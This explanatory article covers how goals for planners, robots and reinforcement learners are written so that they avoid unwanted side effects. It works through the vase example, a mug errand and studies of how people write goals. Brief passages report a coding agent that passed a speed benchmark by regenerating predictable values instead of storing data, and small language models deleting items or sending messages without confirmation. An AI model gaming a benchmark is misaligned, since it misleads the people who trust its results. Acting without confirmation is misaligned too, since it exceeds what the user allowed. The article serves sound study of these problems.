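# Specifying goals for robots and planning agents without unintended side effects

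## What a side effect is and why a planner causes one

In automated planning, a branch of artificial intelligence, a person describes the current situation, the available actions and the facts that should hold at the end (the goal). A program called a planner then searches for actions that a robot or another program can take to reach the goal. People usually keep the goal short. For example, they specify that a parcel must arrive but leave out the furniture, the doors and the other people in the building. The planned actions may change any of these, and such changes are side effects. Language models can cause side effects too. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small agents should know what their tools do*, tested small language models on office tasks such as managing a calendar and a mailbox, and found that one model deleted something or sent a message 94 times without the user's confirmation.

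### States, actions, goals and rewards

A state is a complete assignment of values to the variables a system uses to describe the world. *Representing States, Actions, and Goals*, a chapter of an online AI textbook at artint.info, describes a delivery robot's world with five variables: the robot's location (one of four), whether it has coffee, whether Sam wants coffee, whether mail is waiting, and whether the robot has the mail. That makes 4 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 64 states. A fluent is a true-or-false variable that actions can change, such as "the robot has coffee".

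An action has a precondition, which must hold before the robot can act, and effects, which are the values the action changes. To pick up coffee, the robot must be at the coffee shop with no coffee in hand, and the only effect is that it now has coffee. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the initial state to one that satisfies the goal condition, which is a set of facts that must hold when the plan ends. Other facts can take any value. If the goal is that Sam no longer wants coffee, 32 of the 64 states satisfy it, and in half of those the mail is still waiting.

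The classic notation for all this is STRIPS, after the planner that ran on Shakey, one of the first robots to use AI. It treats a state s as the set of fluents that are true, and it describes an action a by three sets: the preconditions Pre(a), the fluents the action makes true, Add(a), and the fluents it makes false, Del(a). If Pre(a) ⊆ s, the next state is

(s \ Del(a)) ∪ Add(a)

and a plan succeeds if the goal set G is a subset of the final state. The subset sign matters here. A final state that contains G passes the test whatever else has become true or false along the way.

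When actions have uncertain outcomes, researchers mostly use a Markov decision process instead. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward, which is a number the agent receives at each step. A policy assigns an action to every state, and the agent looks for the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards, often with later rewards counting for less. In an example from artint.info's *Decision Processes*, Sam is healthy or sick each weekend and can party or relax. When he is healthy, partying gives a reward of 10 and relaxing gives 7, but partying carries a 30% chance of making him sick, compared with 5% for relaxing. If each weekend counts 0.8 times as much as the one before, his best policy is to party when healthy and relax when sick. Rewards and goal conditions differ in what they can express,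 but they share a gap. A variable that never affects the reward, now or later, has no influence on the policy.

### The vase

*Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, 2022) defines a side effect as any change to the state that results from carrying out a plan and that the goal did not explicitly prescribe. The position paper *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* (Klassen, McIlraith and Muise, 2022) refers instead to changes in the real world, because a plan can have effects that an inaccurate model fails to predict. This wider definition is better for robots because they act on real objects.

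Neither definition implies harm. A side effect is negative if someone affected by it minds, so the same change can be negative for one party and welcome to another. In an example from Klassen and colleagues, a robot still has the screwdriver when it finishes its work, which is convenient for the robot but inconvenient for anyone else who needs one. Harms also differ in how reversible they are. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) contrasts marks on a wall, which someone can paint over even if the robot cannot, with a broken vase, which cannot be restored.

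*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that has to move a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. If the designer rewards the robot only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over. The paper explains that an objective about one aspect of a large environment "may implicitly express indifference over other aspects of the environment".

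A planner ranks plans by some measure, commonly the number of steps or the total cost. A variable that enters neither the goal nor the measure has zero weight, so a plan that breaks a vase and saves one step ranks above a plan that spares it. A person who does not care about the vase will usually walk round it anyway, out of habit or manners, but a planner has neither. This is why Amodei and colleagues warn of major disruption for the sake of "even a tiny advantage". If the shortest route happened to miss the vase, the vase would survive, and the designer would not learn that the objective omits it.

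The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but a room holds many other things the robot could damage. Amodei and colleagues mention short-circuiting an electrical socket and damaging the walls. They also expect side effects to be negative on average, because a room that people live or work in already reflects their preferences, and disturbing it tends to make it fit those preferences less well. That seems right for a tidy office, but the argument is about averages, so the designer can't use it to tell which particular change someone will mind.

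*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world with limited resources in which an agent's objective covers only some of the attributes a person cares about. It identifies conditions under which optimising any fixed incomplete objective eventually leaves the person arbitrarily worse off, whatever the starting state. This result concerns an agent that keeps optimising, so a robot that moves one box and stops has much less opportunity to do damage. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) extends the model to agents whose objectives cover every attribute the person cares about, and finds conditions under which those objectives can still be catastrophic.

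### The mug errand

Suppose a robot has to take a mug from a table to a desk. It describes the world with four variables: whether the mug is on the table or at the desk, whether the vase is intact or broken, whether the door is open or closed, and how many points of battery remain. At the start, the mug is on the table, the vase is intact, the door is closed, and the battery has 100 points. Each step uses 1 point. Nobody can mend the vase once it breaks, but the robot can open or close the door at any time. The goal condition is only that the mug is at the desk.

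Three plans reach the goal. Plan A takes the direct route past the vase and knocks it over. Plan B goes through the door and leaves it open. Plan C goes through the door and closes it again.

| | Steps | Mug | Vase | Door | Battery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | table | intact | closed | 100 |
| Plan A | 4 | desk | broken | closed | 96 |
| Plan B | 6 | desk | intact | open | 94 |
| Plan C | 7 | desk | intact | closed | 93 |

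All three final states satisfy the goal condition, so a planner that looks for the shortest plan chooses by step count. It compares 4, 6 and 7 steps and returns plan A, which breaks the vase but uses two points less battery than the next shortest plan. A reward function that gives a fixed amount for delivery and subtracts 1 per step ranks the plans the same way, because only the total step penalty differs.

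Most people who own a vase would reject that outcome, so the goal is underspecified, meaning that it can be satisfied by outcomes its author would reject. The other changes in the table are less clear-cut. The open door in plan B is a side effect, but whether it is a negative one depends on why the door was closed. Every plan also runs down the battery, which is a side effect by the definition, although hardly anyone would mind it. A robot that refused to cause any side effect could therefore never move the mug.

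### Missing from the goal, or missing from the model

In this errand, the planner's model includes a variable for the vase and predicts that plan A will leave it "broken". The planner still returns plan A because the goal omits the vase. Once someone thinks of the problem, it is easy to fix by adding "vase intact" to the goal condition. Plan A then fails the goal test, and plan B, at 6 steps, becomes the shortest plan that passes.

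If the model has no variable for the vase but the real vase is still there, the predicted final state of plan A becomes mug at desk, door closed, battery 96, which shows no side effect. The person writing the goal cannot protect the vase, because the model's vocabulary has no term for it. Telling the planner to change as little as possible would not help either. The planner would choose plan A, because its model predicts that plan A leaves the door as it was and uses the least battery.

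This is common in robots, whose models often include only the features that matter for the assigned task, as Saisubramanian and colleagues point out. They cite a robot vacuum cleaner in Florida that ran over animal faeces and continued its cleaning cycle, smearing the mess around the house. It was presumably doing well by the measure of floor covered. Some abstraction is unavoidable, and useful. Quartey (2026), in *Scaling Trusted Autonomy*, a dissertation on robots whose behaviour people can check, observes that a book can lie at many positions on a table while the fluent "book on table" stays true. Quartey adds that omitting such differences does no harm so long as they do not matter to the reasoning. However, abstraction means that a planner can guarantee a plan only relative to the specification, the action model and the link between symbols and physical objects.

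In an intermediate case, the model can contain the vase variable but not list the breakage as an effect of the action "drive past the table". If the author then adds "vase intact" to the goal, the planner will predict that plan A satisfies it, and the vase will still break. The author can quickly find the fault by checking the predicted final state, since the goal needs work if the damage appears there and the model needs work if the damage appears only in the actual room.

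*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) makes nearly the same division in software engineering. It distinguishes a requirement gap, between what people want and what they wrote down, from a model gap, between the test environment and the world. One coding agent, asked to speed up a program that stores and returns data, raised its throughput sixfold by regenerating the benchmark's predictable values instead of storing them. The written requirements did not say that the program must store what users supply, and the benchmark used only predictable values, to which real users would not be limited. Closing one gap would not have closed the other. Likewise, in the vase example, a richer model with the old goal still produces plan A.

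### The frame problem is a different problem

Readers who know some logic may take all this for the frame problem, which McCarthy and Hayes raised in 1969. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* explains it with two rules: painting an object gives it a new colour, and moving an object gives it a new position. Suppose a red object in the house is painted blue and then moved to the garden. From these rules, we can prove in classical logic that it is now in the garden but not that it is blue, because neither rule rules out that moving an object changes its colour. One remedy is to write frame axioms, which state what each action leaves unchanged. With M actions and N properties that takes almost M × N axioms, or close to 10,000 for 50 actions and 200 properties. Researchers therefore tried to formalise a general default, the law of inertia, by which a property stays the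 same unless there is evidence of change. According to the encyclopedia, the technical problem is more or less solved. STRIPS builds the default in, since whatever an action does not add or delete carries over.

The frame problem concerns how to describe what an action leaves unchanged, while side effects depend on which action a planner picks given those descriptions. Even a planner that handles the frame problem flawlessly, and so correctly predicts that plan A breaks the vase and leaves the door closed, still picks plan A.

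Amodei and colleagues note in a footnote that the two problems seem related. They overlap when a model omits an effect, because the law of inertia then produces a false prediction. If nobody wrote down that driving past the table breaks the vase, the model predicts that the vase will stay intact, whereas a model without the default would make no prediction either way. The encyclopedia gives an example in which a robot takes a teacup from a cupboard and updates the cup's location, but not that of a spoon resting in the cup.

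### Why the problem stayed hidden in planning

Researchers in classical planning largely overlooked underspecified goals, according to Klassen and colleagues, partly because of how planning domains were built. One person or team wrote both the model and the goal for a particular task. The model contained the fluents that the task needed, often with no symbols for side effects, and the goal covered the parts of the modelled state that the person or team wanted to change. A planner using such a model cannot take the vase into account because the model does not include it. The standard competition benchmarks in planning also assume that the goals state everything anyone wants, so a planner could do well on them for years without the problem arising.

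Models that a program learns from data break up this arrangement. In their position paper, Klassen and colleagues list ways in which the author of a goal can then go wrong:

- The author does not realise that the side effect can happen. Someone who had built the model by hand might have had to think about it.
- The author does not know that the model has a fluent for the vase, or misjudges what a learned fluent such as "small" covers.
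- The model has no such fluent, or wrongly shows the damage as impossible.
- The author expects the system to fill in the rest by common sense, as another person would. This becomes likelier when untrained people give orders, or when software turns their plain-language instructions into goals.

A learned model can also help. A model intended for general use may have a very large vocabulary, in which case its predicted final state includes the broken vase even though nobody mentioned vases. A planner can then at least count such changes and try to limit them. The paper argues from how people build and use models and reports no experiments, so how often each error occurs in practice is an open question. Its argument also depends on the learned vocabulary being rich enough, so it calls for methods that learn more of an action's effects than any one objective requires.

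Some recent robots learn more selectively. In *Recover, Discover, Plan*, Li, Mishra and colleagues (2026) had a simulated robot extend its vocabulary by learning from its failures. When a drawer that was not fully open kept it from grasping a hammer, the robot learned to pull the drawer, and then acquired a fluent for whether the drawer is open. The method adds a candidate fluent only if it improves a score for planning. This works well for completing tasks, with an average success rate of 70% on new combinations of tasks across four simulated domains. But the robot acquires "open" because the drawer stopped it, and it would not acquire a fluent for a broken vase if the breakage did not register as a failure.

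## Writing the goal: conditions, numerical targets and rewards

Even when a robot's model has a variable for the vase, a designer still has to write the goal in a form the planner can use. The designer can list facts that must hold at the end, give target values for the robot to approach, or assign scores to states and actions. These forms differ in how they treat variables the designer never thought about and in how much the designer has to know beforehand.

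### Lists of facts

A goal condition is the easiest kind of goal to write, and in robotics it is often a single fact. In *UniPlan* (2026), a vision-language model (a language model that also takes images) turns photographs and an instruction into a planning problem. One example goal is for a red apple to be in an orange bowl. The model is prompted to include only relevant objects and initial facts, so it could leave an ornament that nobody mentioned and that blocks nothing out of the problem before planning starts.

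LIBERO, a set of test tasks for robot arms, has short goals. According to *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026), which breaks down the benchmark's task files, all ten tasks in one group share the goal that a bowl is on a plate. In another group of ten, the goal is always that a named object is in a basket. A robot that knocked over other objects while putting the named one in the basket would still satisfy that goal.

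An ordinary goal condition also covers only the final state. *Initial States and Goals*, a section of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, calls this an achievement goal and defines three alternatives. A maintenance goal must hold in every state the agent passes through. A transient goal must hold at some point during the plan. A resource goal is to minimize the use of a resource, such as fuel or time.

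For the vase in the mug errand, achievement and maintenance goals are equivalent because nobody can mend the vase, so if it is intact at the end, it was intact throughout. They differ for the door, where "door closed" as an achievement goal allows plan C, which opens the door and closes it again. As a maintenance goal, it rules out both plans that use the door, and if the vase must also survive, none of the three plans is left. Keeping the door closed throughout is too strict for most offices, but it would be right if the door was keeping a cat in. Both kinds of goal protect only the facts the author lists, and protecting unlisted facts takes a different kind of constraint.

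### Target values for the whole state

Positions, temperatures and battery levels are numbers. For these, the author can write a vector g that contains a desired value for each variable in the state s. Ding, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizing Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Variational Causal Reasoning*, use the strictest version, in which the agent earns a reward of 1 only if s equals g. A robot with continuous measurements would almost never hit every value exactly, so *Imagine Beyond!* (2025) gives the reward whenever the distance between s and g is below a threshold. A graded version, which Zadaianchuk, Seitzer and Martius (2020), in *Self-Supervised Visual Reinforcement Learning with Object-Centric Representations*, give as an example, is

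r(s) = −‖s − g‖

With this reward, the agent gains a little from every bit of progress.

A full target specifies a value for every variable, while a goal condition leaves unlisted variables free. The author of a full target can copy the current state and change only the value that should change, which can protect the vase even if the author never thought about it. This works as intended only if the author knows the right value of every variable and the robot can measure them all. Adding up errors in different units must also make sense, only the final state can matter, and the robot must be able to reach it.

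The mug errand violates two of these assumptions. Copying the start state and moving the mug gives the target "mug at desk, vase intact, door closed, battery 100". Suppose the mug, vase and door each have an error of 0 if they match the target and 1 if they don't, and the planner adds up the squared errors of all four variables. Plan A breaks the vase and uses 4 points of battery, for a total of 1 + 4² = 17. Plan B leaves the door open and uses 6 points, for a total of 1 + 6² = 37. Plan C leaves the vase intact and the door closed but uses 7 points, for a total of 7² = 49. Plan A ends closest to the target, so the robot breaks the vase even though the target includes an intact one.

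Now suppose someone records the battery level as a fraction of a full charge. The target becomes 1.00, and the three plans miss it by 0.04, 0.06 and 0.07. The totals are now 1.0016 for plan A, 1.0036 for plan B and 0.0049 for plan C. Plan C is now closest by a wide margin, although the robot, the rooms and the owner's wishes are the same as before.

A point of battery and a broken vase are different kinds of loss, and adding them sets an exchange rate between them whether or not anyone chose one. Control engineers set this rate deliberately, by giving each variable a weight:

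E = Σ wᵢ(sᵢ − gᵢ)²

*MPC for tracking zone regions* (Ferramosca, Limon and colleagues, 2010) uses weights of this kind in model predictive control (MPC), a method common in chemical plants. The controller predicts how the plant will respond to different series of adjustments, finds the series with the lowest total penalty, makes the first adjustment, and then repeats the calculation.

In the errand, let w be the weight on a squared point of battery, and give the other three variables a weight of 1. Plan C then beats plan A if 49w < 1 + 16w, which means w < 1/33. Measuring battery in points sets w to 1 and measuring it in fractions sets w to 1/10,000, so the choice of unit determines which plan wins, without any judgement about vases.

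The robot can also stay where it is. Its only error is then the undelivered mug, so the total is 1, far below 17. With the battery measured in points, a planner that is free to do nothing would therefore leave the mug on the table. Plan C beats doing nothing only if w is below 1/49. For weights between 1/49 and 1/33, plan C is the best way to deliver the mug, but doing nothing has a lower total.

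This happens because the robot can't move without using charge, which makes the target unreachable. Rolf and Asada (2014), in *Where do goals come from?*, would not call such a target a goal. They define a goal as an "equivalence set of world states" that an agent wants to achieve through its own action. A sunny day is only a wish, because the agent can't bring it about, and by that standard so is a delivered mug with an untouched battery. "Equivalence set" means that some variables are irrelevant and can take any value. Rolf and Asada's example from motor control is room temperature.

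Chemical engineers meet unreachable targets often enough to design for them. An operator may enter a setpoint, the desired value of a controlled variable, at which the plant cannot run stably. Limon, Alvarado and colleagues (2008) describe a controller that then steers the plant to the closest state in which it can settle. *Unreachable Setpoints in Model Predictive Control* presents another controller for the same situation. Such methods make an impossible target harmless if somebody has carefully chosen the weights that define which state is closest. In the errand, however, the units determined which state was closest, and the robot broke the vase by going to that state.

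A system can also learn how to measure its closeness to a goal. In *Unsupervised Control through Non-Parametric Discriminative Rewards* (2018), the learned reward measures similarity only in the parts of the environment that the agent can control. When a goal state includes objects that move by themselves, the agent tends to match the controllable parts as closely as it can. This would help if a target accidentally included the position of a passing colleague, but it would not solve the problem in the errand example, because the robot's actions affect both the vase and the battery.

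### Fewer variables, wider ranges

The simplest fix is to leave the battery out of the target. Zadaianchuk and colleagues use a function m that keeps only the relevant part of the state, so the reward is −‖m(s) − g‖. In *Self-Improving Vision-Language-Action Models with Data Generation via Residual RL* (2025), the robot succeeds once selected goal-relevant features are within a tolerance of the target. *InterPrior* (2026), a system that controls simulated people as they handle objects, keeps the goal in the format of a full observation and adds a string of ones and zeros to mark which entries count. The selection is random during training, so a single controller learns to pursue many partial goals.

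Another fix is to accept a range of values. A value inside the range has zero error, and the error of a value outside it is its distance from the nearest end. The table shows the squared error in the errand under several targets, including the two above.

| Target | Stay put | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four variables, battery in points | 1 | 17 | 37 | 49 |
| All four variables, battery as a fraction | 1 | 1.0016 | 1.0036 | 0.0049 |
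| Mug, vase and door only | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Mug and vase only | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Mug, vase, door, and battery at 90 points or more | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

If the author drops the battery from the target, plan C meets it exactly and no exchange rate is needed. If the author also drops the door, plans B and C tie, and a planner that breaks ties by number of steps leaves the door open. The range in the last row gives the same result as dropping the battery, but it would also count against a robot that returned with its battery nearly flat.

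To write a partial goal, someone has to decide which state variables to leave out, which takes knowledge that a full target state seemed to make unnecessary. In *DisCo RL*, Nasiriany, Pong and colleagues (2021) point out that designing such a goal by hand takes effort and insight from the user, and is very difficult when the state is an image. They also describe tasks that no fixed set of values can express. For example, a robot packing items into a box has to put them in the right place relative to the box, wherever the box is.

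Their alternative is to describe the goal as a probability distribution over states and to reward the agent for reaching likely ones. With a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution, the reward is

r(s) = −½ (s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ)

where μ holds the most desired values and the matrix Σ describes how far, and in what combinations, the variables may depart from them. If a variable may vary widely, its errors cost little, and ignoring a variable is the limiting case in which all its values are equally likely. The off-diagonal entries of the matrix can tie variables together. For a box and an item on a line, they make it possible to penalise only the squared difference between the two positions, so that both at 2 metres is as good as both at 5.

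The user can set these numbers by hand or supply examples of successful final states, from which the program estimates μ and Σ. Examples could remove much of the trouble with the errand. If every past delivery ended with an intact vase, a closed door and a battery between 85 and 95, the program would penalize a broken vase heavily and a difference of a few points of charge only lightly, and it would set a battery target the robot can reach. It would also heavily penalize changes to anything else that happened to be constant in the examples, whether or not the user cares about it.

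In *Adaptation of Task Goal States from Prior Knowledge*, Costinescu and Burschka (2025) argue that people rarely want exact values in household tasks. Clean knives can go anywhere in their section of the drawer, and a cup counts as empty even if a trace of water remains. In their system, a goal can fix a property, give a range for it, or allow any value. So that users don't have to specify all of this by hand, the robot watches one demonstration, compares the scene before and after, and asks the user which differences matter.

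In one demonstration, a person pours milk into a bowl. Both the bowl and the carton change, but the user leaves the carton out of the goal because it was only a means of filling the bowl. The person may also have moved the bowl by accident, so the user picks the level of its contents as the property that matters. The final level is 0.3 litres, and the user accepts anything from 0.28 to 0.32. The user also widens "this bowl" to any liquid container. Specifying this goal takes ten questions, and the number grows with the number of objects, the properties of each object, and the details each range requires.

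The resulting goal requires the scene to include a liquid container that holds between 0.28 and 0.32 litres. A jug that already held that much water would satisfy it before the robot had poured anything. Widening the goal made it easier to achieve in a new kitchen, but also allowed outcomes that a person who wanted cereal would reject. The questions concern properties that changed in the demonstration, so they would not prompt the user to protect something the demonstrator had carefully avoided.

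Chemical plants commonly use ranges as targets. Ferramosca and colleagues distinguish variables that should have an exact value, such as production rate and product quality, from those that only need to stay within a zone, such as levels, pressures and temperatures. Inside a zone, no point is better than another. A tank is useful partly because its level can rise and fall to even out the flow between two sections of the plant, which a fixed target would prevent. The zones apply to the state in which the plant eventually settles, and the plant may leave them temporarily on the way there, so anything that must hold at every moment needs a separate constraint. Operators can also choose a zone that the plant can't reach, often because they don't know the plant's limits, and the controller must handle that too.

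All these targets assume that the robot knows the values it is comparing. *Specifying and achieving goals in open uncertain robot-manipulation domains* (Kaelbling, LaGrassa and Lozano-Pérez, 2021) deals with robots that don't, by writing goals about what the robot should believe. In one example, the robot must believe with probability at least 0.9 that an object is a heavy green can (400 grams or more), and with the same probability that this object is on the desk. The robot sees a green can but can't tell its weight by looking, so it moves a box out of the way and picks the can up. The can weighs 100 grams, so the robot plans to search an area it has not yet seen. The goal does not mention the position of the box, so moving it is a side effect of finding out which object the goal refers to.

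### Pictures and masks

A photograph of the desired scene also specifies a target state, with the contents of the picture as its variables. It can be much quicker to provide than a description because it shows where each object goes and how far apart the objects should be. *In-Context Robot Learning with VLM Agents* (2026) reports that the model GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all three attempts at each of two tasks, arranging objects in a T shape and arranging fruit, after receiving an image of the final layout.

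A goal image shows the robot the result it should produce, but also everything else in view. Because the goal scene doesn't exist yet, researchers often have a program create the image by editing a picture of the present scene, and any accidental edit becomes part of the target. *Goal Images Are Control Targets* (Chatterjee, Shrirao and colleagues, 2026) compared image generators by how often simulated robots succeeded with their pictures. Success depended almost entirely on whether the picture showed the right object in the right final state, with a rank correlation of about 0.9, while the correlation for photorealism was about zero. Strong general-purpose editors sometimes added objects or changed things that the instruction had not mentioned.

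Their own method first predicts where the object is and where it should end up, and during training it penalises any change to the picture outside those two regions. On chains of five tasks in the CALVIN benchmark, robots succeeded 30.9% of the time with the method's images and 4.4% with those of Gemini 3 Pro Image, a much larger Google model. But on a second benchmark, designed to match real robots more closely, Gemini's images came first.

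*PROVE* (2026), a method for judging whether a mobile robot has completed its task, relies less directly on the generated picture. An image model edits the initial scene to show a plausible successful outcome, with instructions to preserve unrelated elements. Another model, told that the picture may be wrong, uses it to make a written list of success conditions more precise. For example, it may add that the object must be fully inside a container, supported and released. This keeps the picture's spatial detail without making every pixel part of the goal, but it again leaves the background free to change.

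Even an accurate picture needs a suitable measure of distance. *ForeSay* (Xie, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a simulated robot arm that had to put an object into a basket without disturbing anything else. It used rearranged scenes from LIBERO, whose original goal is only that the object ends up in the basket. A placement counted as safe if no other object, including the basket, moved more than 10 millimetres or turned more than 15 degrees. At each step the planner considered 500 possible motions. For each one, a world model (a program that predicts the results of actions) predicted how the scene would look afterwards, as numerical features for 256 patches of the image.

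A planner that considered only the distance to the release point above the basket placed the object in 30 of 264 trials and disturbed something each time. When the planner also scored each prediction by its distance from a goal image, safe placements rose from zero to 35.6%. Xie and colleagues then compared the same image and predictions in a different feature space, which another program had learned from pictures paired with text, and safe placements rose to 70.1%.

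Part of the reason is that the obstacles covered only about 7 of the 256 patches, so they hardly affect a distance averaged over the whole picture. When Xie and colleagues restricted the distance to those patches, it became better at identifying motions that led to contact. An object's weight accidentally depends on how much of the picture it covers, just as the battery's weight in the errand example depended on the choice of units. How much the new feature space helps depends on the training run. In tests with stored model responses, three versions of it gave between 137 and 202 safe placements out of 264, compared with 97 for the original features.

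The researchers also replaced the goal image with sentences that a vision-language model wrote at each step to describe how the next frame should look. With these descriptions, 84.1% of placements were safe. With two goal images per trial, one for the approach and one for the end, 86.4% were safe, but those images came from an earlier successful run in the same layout, which a robot in a new room would not have.

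A mask is a much sparser kind of picture, in which the pixels that belong to the target object are on and all others are off. Shahriar, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Object Masks as Goal Representations for Visual Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, use masks because real robots seldom have exact target positions. Measuring a position in three dimensions takes special cameras, and transparent or reflective objects make it less accurate. With a camera mounted on the robot, the mask grows as the robot approaches the object, so its size can serve as the reward. If the mask fills a fraction f of the image, the reward is

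2 / (1 + e^(−10f)) − 1

which is about 0.24 when the object fills 5% of the view and 0.76 when it fills 20%. Robot arms trained with masks reached both familiar and new objects 99% of the time. The mask needs no photograph of the final scene, but it also gives no information about how the rest of the scene should look. The reward rises as the arm nears its target, even if the arm pushes another object aside on the way.

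### Targets for an average

When outcomes are uncertain, the author can set a target for an average. SatisfIA, a research project on agents that don't maximise an objective, studies goals such as "make the expected total of this quantity equal 3". If its model is correct, the agent can achieve any expected total between the lowest and highest that its policies can produce, but none outside that range. It can do this by following the policy with the highest expected total with some probability and the one with the lowest otherwise, choosing the probability so that the average meets the target.

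This proof also shows what the goal leaves unspecified. In the project's example, an agent that has to restore the global mean temperature to its pre-industrial level could choose at random between causing an ice age and causing a runaway greenhouse effect. In a milder example, an agent can stay at home, take a bus that reaches the market in time with probability 2/3, or walk and be sure to arrive. At the market it buys one or two packs of three apples. If the target is an average of three apples, the agent can walk and buy one pack, or toss a coin to decide between walking to buy two packs and staying at home. Both meet the target, but the coin toss always leaves the agent with either six apples or none.

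If the target in the errand is an expected battery level of 95, the robot can meet it by tossing a coin between plan A, which ends at 96, and plan B, which ends at 94. It then breaks the vase half the time.

SatisfIA's algorithm avoids the extremes by choosing randomly at each step between two moderate actions, one expected to fall short of the target and one expected to exceed it. It sets the probabilities so that the average result matches the target. A maximising agent usually has only one or a few best policies, but many policies meet a target of this kind. The designers can use that freedom to prefer policies with less variable results or fewer changes to the environment, but they have to specify this preference separately because the target covers only the average.

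### Scores for states and actions

A reward function can express all the targets above that concern a state, and in principle a reward can also be rewritten as a target. Nasiriany and colleagues show that any state-dependent reward r(s) corresponds to a goal distribution proportional to e^r(s). Rolf and Asada prove that any reward can be rewritten as a squared distance between a goal and the effect of an action, plus one term for the situation and one for the action. In practice, the forms differ less in what they can express than in what people have to supply.

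*Goals vs. Rewards* (Rani, Booth and Sreedharan, 2025) compares goal conditions with a simple kind of reward function. The person specifying the reward fills in a table with a number for each pair of a fact and an action. When the agent takes an action, its reward is the sum of that action's numbers for all the facts that are true at the time. One action, "exit", ends the task. To convert a goal condition into a reward, Rani and colleagues assign the same positive number to each goal fact for the exit action and zero to everything else. Later rewards count for less, so the agent should reach the goal in as few steps as possible and then exit.

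This conversion needs care because the sum also rewards achieving only part of the goal. Suppose the goal facts in the errand are "mug at desk", "vase intact" and "door closed", each worth 1 on exit. Two of them are true at the start, so a robot that exits immediately receives 2. A robot that carries out plan C first receives 3, but seven steps later. If each step multiplies the value of a reward by 0.9, the later reward is worth 3 × 0.9⁷, or about 1.43. This is less than 2, so the robot exits without touching the mug. With a factor of 0.95, the later reward is worth about 2.10, so the robot delivers the mug. Giving a reward only when all three facts hold together would solve the problem, but a table with one number per fact can't represent that rule.

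Rewards can also make some behaviour optimal that goal conditions can't. If a robot takes a detour to a place it could have reached directly, no condition on the final state makes that route optimal, because the direct route satisfies the same condition in fewer steps. Rani and colleagues prove that some reward always makes such a route optimal, but their proof uses a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every route optimal. It therefore doesn't show that a reward can make only the detour optimal. It would be easier to specify the detour with a transient goal, such as passing a certain window.

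They also define what it means to specify too little or too much. An objective is correct for an intended behaviour if that behaviour is optimal under it. It is underspecified if some other behaviour is also optimal. It is overspecified if the intended behaviour is the only optimal one but a smaller specification would have the same result. The size of a goal is the number of facts in it, and the size of a reward is the number of non-zero entries in its table.

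These definitions suit an experiment because a program can check them, but they don't depend on what the goal's author would accept. If two equally short routes lead round a table, the goal is underspecified even if nobody minds which one the robot takes. Adding a fact that would come true anyway makes a goal overspecified, although it does no harm. In the more practical sense, a goal is overspecified if it requires more than its author needs and so rules out acceptable outcomes. The battery target of 100 is overspecified in that sense, but not by the formal definition, which covers only goals that some plan can achieve.

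### What people write

Rani and colleagues then tested how well people without AI expertise could use the two forms. They recruited 30 participants for the main study, 21 of whom had never taken an AI course. Half of the participants wrote specifications, and the other half predicted behaviour from specifications the researchers supplied. The tasks came from three small domains: a robot carrying a suitcase, an arm stacking blocks, and a self-driving car picking up a passenger and recharging its battery. Each domain had six or seven facts and four or five actions.

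The 15 people who wrote specifications watched a video of the desired behaviour in each domain. They then chose the facts that made up the goal and, separately, filled in scores for a reward, which produced 45 goals and 45 rewards. Only 8 of the 45 goals were correct (18%), compared with 21 of the 45 rewards (47%), although the researchers had expected goals to be easier.

The most common mistake was to include facts that were true only in the middle of the video. For instance, participants listed "the robot is holding the suitcase", although the robot puts the suitcase down at the end. Including this fact made the goal impossible to achieve. Participants seem to have been describing the procedure. The fact would have been reasonable as a transient goal, but the form accepted only facts about the final state. Including a score for holding the suitcase in a reward may do no harm.

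The paper's results table gives a different explanation for the incorrect answers, which made up 82% of the goals and 53% of the rewards. It labels them all "gave subset", meaning that the participant left facts out. According to the text, 75% of the incorrect goals had wrong facts added and "0.027%" had facts missing. The second figure is impossible with only 37 incorrect goals, but 1 divided by 37 is 0.027, so the intended figure was probably one goal, or 2.7%. The text also fits the mistake with the suitcase, so the table's label is probably wrong.

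The scoring also explains some of the gap. A goal with a missing fact counted as incorrect, while a reward that allowed other behaviours besides the intended one counted as correct but underspecified. Without the four rewards in that category, rewards would still lead by 17 to 8.

In two follow-up studies, people did about equally well with goals and rewards. In the first, five new participants watched videos that highlighted when facts became false, and they got 11 of 15 goals and 10 of 15 rewards right. In the second, 15 people worked only on the suitcase task and scored only facts, not actions, and 10 of 15 were correct with each form. The original advantage for rewards therefore seems due in large part to how the videos presented the task. The groups were too small to show that one form is better, but the results give reason to doubt the common assumption that ordinary people can write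 goals but not rewards.

In the main study, 87% of participants found goals easier to specify than rewards. They rated rewards as more mentally demanding (12.7 against 9.4 on a scale from 0 to 20) and took about 1.8 times as long to write them. The people who predicted behaviour picked the correct video out of three 93% of the time when given a goal and 91% when given a reward. An author may therefore find goals easy to write and still get them wrong, so watching the predicted behaviour before the robot moves looks like a worthwhile check.

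The researchers had also expected people to underspecify more often than overspecify, but they found the reverse. Among the correct answers in the main study, 6 goals and 16 rewards were overspecified, and most of the incorrect goals had added facts. This seems to contradict the idea that people forget to mention details such as the vase.

But the study could hardly have detected people forgetting to mention something they care about, such as a vase. The interface listed all six or seven facts, so participants only had to decide which ones applied, whereas a person who sends a robot to fetch a mug has to think of the vase unprompted. The participants were also reproducing a behaviour from a video, and the correct answer depended only on that video, so something they cared about that wasn't on the list could not count as an omission. Rani and colleagues caution that their results may not carry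 over to larger domains, where people can't go through every fact. To measure forgetting, a study would have to let people write the goal before they see the list, and then ask them which of the resulting outcomes they would reject.

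## Listing what must not change

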